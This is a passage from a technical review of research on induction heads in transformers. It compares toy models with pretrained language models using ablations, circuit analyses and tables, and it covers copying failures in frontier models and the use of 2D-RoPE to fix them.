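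The controls make this conclusion less certain. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17%, so changes of this size can arise without any loss of induction. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads changes the ranking at 0.5 billion parameters, where the net loss is 10.4 points for natural text, 14.1 with forward exercises and 12.5 with both. At 1 billion parameters, natural text still has the largest loss, at 15.5 points, but backward exercises are close behind at 13.6.

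Induction would also remain important to a model with redundant heads, since removing all three heads in the example would still make the answer wrong. Testing whether the models trained with exercises depend less on induction as a whole would require removing induction heads until no backups were left.

More induction heads do not guarantee better performance. At the two smaller model sizes, training on the exercises made induction heads easier to find but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. The Copy-Paste models copied better than ordinary models despite having fewer induction heads, because another part of the network did the copying instead.

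## The same question put to toy and pretrained models

When a small model learns an operation on an artificial task, four different claims about a full language model may seem to follow.

| Claim about the full model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The operation occurs there | At least one head that performs it, well above chance, on varied text |
| It is common | A count over all heads, with a threshold fixed in advance |
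| It does the same job | A test of what later components take from the head |
| The model depends on it | Worse predictions after removing every head that performs it |

The claims generally get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a later claim can hold without an earlier one, since a model can depend on an operation that only one head performs. The Llama 2 maps of Zhang and colleagues are relevant only to the first claim. Any count for the second depends on the definitions used, because most heads in Oskin's census were diffuse. The third corresponds to Trott's functional axis. Some studies examine both toy and pretrained models, and others can be paired with work on the same task.

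### Learning to copy by shifting and matching

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) begins with a toy task. In each 64-token sequence, a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice, with random filler around it. The model has to predict the second appearance. In training, some tokens are much more frequent than others. The test uses segments of 25 tokens, and all tokens are equally frequent, so knowing the token frequencies from training doesn't help.

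A one-layer model learned only the frequencies. A two-layer model with one head per layer did the same at first, but around step 2,000 it abruptly learned to copy, both on familiar data and on the new test. The first-layer head had become a previous-token head, which kept its attention pattern even on completely random tokens, and the second-layer head had become an induction head.

As in any induction circuit, the second head's keys must read what the first head writes. Suppose the first head has passed on token $y$ and the second is looking for token $x$. The matching score is proportional to

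$$x^\top M y, \qquad M = \big(W_Q^\top W_K\big)^{(2)} \big(W_O W_V\big)^{(1)} ,$$

where the superscripts give the layer. If $M$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to $x^\top y$, which for vectors of equal length is largest when the two tokens are the same. Song and colleagues measured how close $M$ comes to this with

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}} .$$

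The toy model's vectors have 64 entries, so an identity matrix would score about 7.9 and a random matrix close to 0. The score rose sharply when the model learned to copy.

The circuit formed only if the training segments were varied enough. The model learned the rule from a fixed pool of 1,000 segments. With fewer than about 740, it failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments instead. Data variety therefore determined which solution a model learned, as the size of the initial weights did in the composite-anchor tasks.

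Song and colleagues then looked for the same link in ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to models with about 9 billion parameters. They ranked heads by their previous-token and induction scores on repeated random tokens and calculated $z$ for pairs of high-ranking heads. These pairs matched much better than random pairs. In GPT-2 small, the best-matching previous-token head was 4.11, which Wang and colleagues had found by path patching in the name task.

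If the heads all use the same part of the residual stream to exchange records, their matrices should be interchangeable. To test this, Song and colleagues swapped the output-value matrices among the selected previous-token heads and, separately, the query-key matrices among the selected induction heads. The models gave the right tokens only slightly less probability than before, whereas inserting matrices from other heads lowered it considerably. (In Falcon-7B, only one previous-token head had passed the selection, so there was nothing to swap it with.)

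They also estimated the shared directions, or "bridge subspace", from the query-key matrices of the induction heads, keeping 5% of all directions in most models. When they restricted the keys to this subspace in the quarter of heads with the highest induction scores, copying accuracy fell only mildly. Removing the subspace and leaving the other 95% did much more damage. That damage is partly expected, because the subspace was estimated from the heads that do the matching. The mild drop is more informative, since it means that a small part of the residual stream carries almost everything these heads need.

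This is good evidence for the third claim, at least on repeated random text, because the previous-token heads supply records to induction heads in both kinds of model. It leaves the second claim open because Song and colleagues set the number of heads themselves, by labeling a fixed number of top-ranking heads in each model.

To test whether models depend on induction heads, Song and colleagues removed these heads and left the previous-token heads in place. In eight models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, removing the 50 strongest induction heads did far more harm than removing 50 random heads when the prompt used arbitrary symbols for names or categories. Removing the induction heads had little effect when the prompt used ordinary names and labels. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memorised facts in the ordinary versions. Memorised facts could explain how a model sorts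 objects into sports, plants and animals, but not how it picks the right one of two randomly chosen names. In the name task, other heads probably detect the repeated name.

A similar test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with ten worked examples in the prompt. A second version of the problems replaces names and objects with symbols and changes the numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent with all heads, without the strongest induction heads, and without the same number of randomly chosen heads.

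| Model | Heads removed | GSM8K | Version with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 11 / 1 / 7 | 29 / 8 / 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 59 / 21 / 52 | 87 / 53 / 80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 89 / 92 / 90 | 96 / 95 / 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | 89 / 51 / 87 | 96 / 51 / 94 |

Each test used 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Llama 3 70B lost nothing without 100 of its 5,120 heads but about 40 points without 250. Other heads probably took over until too many were gone, so stopping the experiment at 100 would have made the model seem not to depend on induction heads for these problems.

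### A name task that two heads can solve

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small for the sentence about Mary and John. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to solve a symbolic version of the task perfectly.

Each input consists of a start token, three names and a marker. After "John, Mary, Mary" the answer is John, and after "John, Mary, John" it is Mary. With six possible names there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The model has no feed-forward layers or normalisation, and its vectors have eight entries.

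A model with a single head attended about equally to the first two names and gave each a probability of about 50%. With two heads, the model split the work. Write $c$ for the direction of the correct name and $w$ for that of the wrong one. The first head's output points mostly along $c + w$ and the second head's along $c - w$, so adding them gives

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c .$$

The split is not perfectly clean, as Adhikari notes, because the second head's output also points partly along $c + w$.

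Neither head in the toy model needs a record of the token before each name. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads use shifts to provide such records, and the circuit works much worse without them. So if a toy model doesn't use an operation, that is only weak evidence that a full model can do without it.

Much of the difference comes from how the task was simplified. In the toy task, the names always occupy positions two, three and four, so a model could get the answer by adding the first two names and subtracting the third, without searching for them. In real sentences, the names can be anywhere and other words come between them, so the model first has to find them. GPT-2 small also has to recognise from the sentence that a name should come next, and choose from about 50,000 tokens instead of eight. Its heads also contribute to many other predictions. Since the toy model trained on all 60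 sequences, its perfect score doesn't show whether it could handle a new combination of names.

Adhikari suggests that broad training may make the circuits of pretrained models more complex than a single task requires. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the task and the training, so GPT-2 small may have extra heads because full sentences require them. Training a small model only on this task, with full sentences, would help separate the two explanations.

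The toy task has a second solution. Adhikari trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, then removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, values and keys, one at a time. Accuracy fell by almost 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. The heads that copy Mary's name in GPT-2 small also depend on earlier heads through their queries. The two-layer model is therefore a somewhat better guide to GPT-2 small than the one-layer model, although both were trained on the same 60 sequences.

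### Why large models fail to copy some strings

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used small models to look for the cause of a failure in large ones. In June 2026, they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus to repeat strings made of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. The models also had to turn lists of 200 to 500 numbers into Python lists. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low in Gemini, and counted a single wrong symbol as failure. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer.

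Three of the models also had to copy 1,000-symbol strings made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols and then flipping each symbol with a small probability. The models copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact.

One would expect this if the models copy by matching context, as an induction head does. Suppose a model is copying the string 0 1 1 0 1 0 and has already written 0 1. That pair occurs twice in the original, followed once by 1 and once by 0, so matching two symbols does not determine which comes next. In a random binary string of 1,000 symbols, a head would have to match about 20 symbols to make such repeats unlikely. The nearly periodic strings are harder to copy this way. With a flip probability of 2%, about 20 of the 1,000 symbols are flipped. The symbols before a flip also occur in many other places, where the unflipped symbol usually follows, so matching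 tends to undo the flip. Even if a model reproduced each flip with a probability of 95%, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

The alternative is to copy by position. If $n$ is the length of the string and $b$ the number of tokens between the original and the copy, the next symbol to write is always

$$n + b - 1$$

places back. With three tokens in between, that is 102 places for a string of 100 and 1,002 for a string of 1,000. A shift head has one fixed distance, so it can't do this for strings of different lengths. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. They also proved that a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy strings up to a length that grows with the size of its weights. The architecture therefore allows a positional solution, but training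 may not find it.

To see what models learn in training, they trained small ones on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols. When both symbols were equally likely in the training strings, the models copied similar strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one symbol was much more frequent. Training on strings with unequal frequencies mostly solved this problem, but with this training, none of the standard position encodings they tried worked reliably on longer strings.

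In one rotary model with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, the first layer showed two attention patterns. Some attention went to the tokens that mark the boundaries of the string, which could help the model work out its position. Other attention went a fixed distance back, a shift that could supply the context for matching. The second-layer head should have followed the right position through the string, but on a string of 100 symbols that the model copied wrongly, it also attended at regular intervals to wrong positions nearby. On a string longer than any in training, attention to the boundary tokens stopped once the copy passed the trained range.

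Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes the positional and contextual rules. The patterns fit this conclusion well and rule out a purely positional rule on these inputs, but they do not show what each head contributes. The swap test of Urrutia and colleagues could help separate the two rules.

The evidence from the frontier models is only behavioural, because the researchers observed their outputs and not their attention heads. The models' sensitivity to repetition suggests that they use context matching and that it affects exact copying, but other causes, such as counting errors, could contribute. In the Python task, each list repeats the same short cycle exactly, so a matching head would usually find the right next number but couldn't determine when to stop.

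*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports a similar limit for a family of retrieval and copying tasks. Pretraining strengthens induction circuits and makes forward copying easier, but models still have trouble when the item they need to find is not unique. The toy analysis therefore also describes which inputs are hard for pretrained models.

### Predicting when induction heads form

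Toy experiments and theory also make predictions about the course of training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured it in language models. Their main analysis covers 29 models that they trained on web text, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. For each model, they recorded when the highest induction score began to rise steeply. If each update uses $B$ texts of $C$ tokens, the number of updates before this point is approximately

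$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}} .$$

The number of parameters made no significant difference. For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula puts the formation of induction heads at about 400 updates, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Trott saw previous-token attention in Pythia begin to rise only at around step 1,000. An induction head should not form before the previous-token shift it relies on, so the discrepancy probably comes from differences in method. Pythia's public checkpoints also jump from step 512 to step 1,000, which makes the exact timing hard to determine.

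Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy because the number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$, so $B$ and $C$ enter both sides of the comparison. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. That is good for such a simple rule, but all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, so the formula is untested on large models with other settings.

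Longer contexts delay learning in both the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues and a toy recall task studied by Zucchet and colleagues (2025). In the language models, doubling the context reduced the number of updates needed for learning by about 35%. Each update contained twice as many tokens, though, so the total number of tokens rose by about 30%. The disagreement with the toy results therefore depends partly on whether learning time is measured in updates or tokens. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer natural text makes the right token harder to find but also contains more repeated pairs to learn from. A toy task with a fixed number of useful repetitions includes only the added difficulty of finding the token.

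They defined two quantities to study repetition directly. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E are followed by the same tokens as before, but the second B and the second F are not, so the reliability is 0.5.

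Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on sequences generated from natural word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of the two. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values reversed. In both cases, 9% of the tokens begin a repeated pair. What differs is whether looking back usually gives the right answer. Reliability had more than twice the effect of frequency in the fitted model, and the boundary between success and failure was roughly

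$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378} .$$

At a frequency of 0.1, a model therefore needs a reliability of about 0.37, and at 0.9 it needs about 0.16.

Conclusions from one toy setting may not hold even in another toy setting. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues used fully artificial data in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions. By the main measure, no induction heads formed, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9, though other measures showed partial signs of them. Song and colleagues also drew their tokens independently, but their two-layer model learned induction. The obvious difference is that they repeated whole segments of at least ten tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues controlled only repeated pairs. Dependence between neighbouring tokens therefore seems necessary in Aoyama and colleagues'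 design, but not in general.

This study addresses only the first of the four claims, because it tracks the best head in each model and does not remove any heads. It also measures induction heads but not the shifts that feed them. It is useful because it identifies conditions under which ordinary training produces the circuit.

### The case for toy tasks

Despite these failures, toy tasks are useful because two different rules would often give the same answer in a pretrained model, and natural text rarely allows researchers to tell them apart. In the binary task, counting positions and matching both work on most short random strings. Because Wen and colleagues knew the correct rule and controlled the data, they could construct strings on which the two give different answers. Song and colleagues likewise found the threshold of about 740 segments by changing only the size of the pool. That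 would be hard to do with the trillions of tokens used to train a modern language model.

A toy result can also lead to a prediction to test at a larger scale. If copying fails because the distance to the right symbol changes with string length, an encoding that keeps the distance constant should help. Wen and colleagues therefore developed 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column coordinate and starts a new row at every line break. When a line break separates the original from the copy, the next symbol is always in the previous row at a fixed column offset, so a single head can find it with a fixed two-dimensional shift. In the toy task, one-layer models with this encoding copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in training.

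The researchers then pretrained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with each encoding and fine-tuned them on binary strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The table gives the percentage of strings that the largest models copied exactly.

| Encoding | 1K symbols | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotary encoding | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

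Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks was similar, at 45.9% with ordinary rotary encoding and 46.8% with 2D-RoPE. As the toy analysis predicted, the change to 2D-RoPE helped models trained on ordinary text.

The prediction held only partly for the pretrained models. They needed fine-tuning on the copying task, and their accuracy still fell at eight times the training length, whereas the toy model could copy strings 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on. 2D-RoPE also relies on line breaks, and it lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues replaced them with another separator. A variant that learns the coordinates from the text still copied longer strings in that test, but the researchers did not pretrain it at the largest scale.
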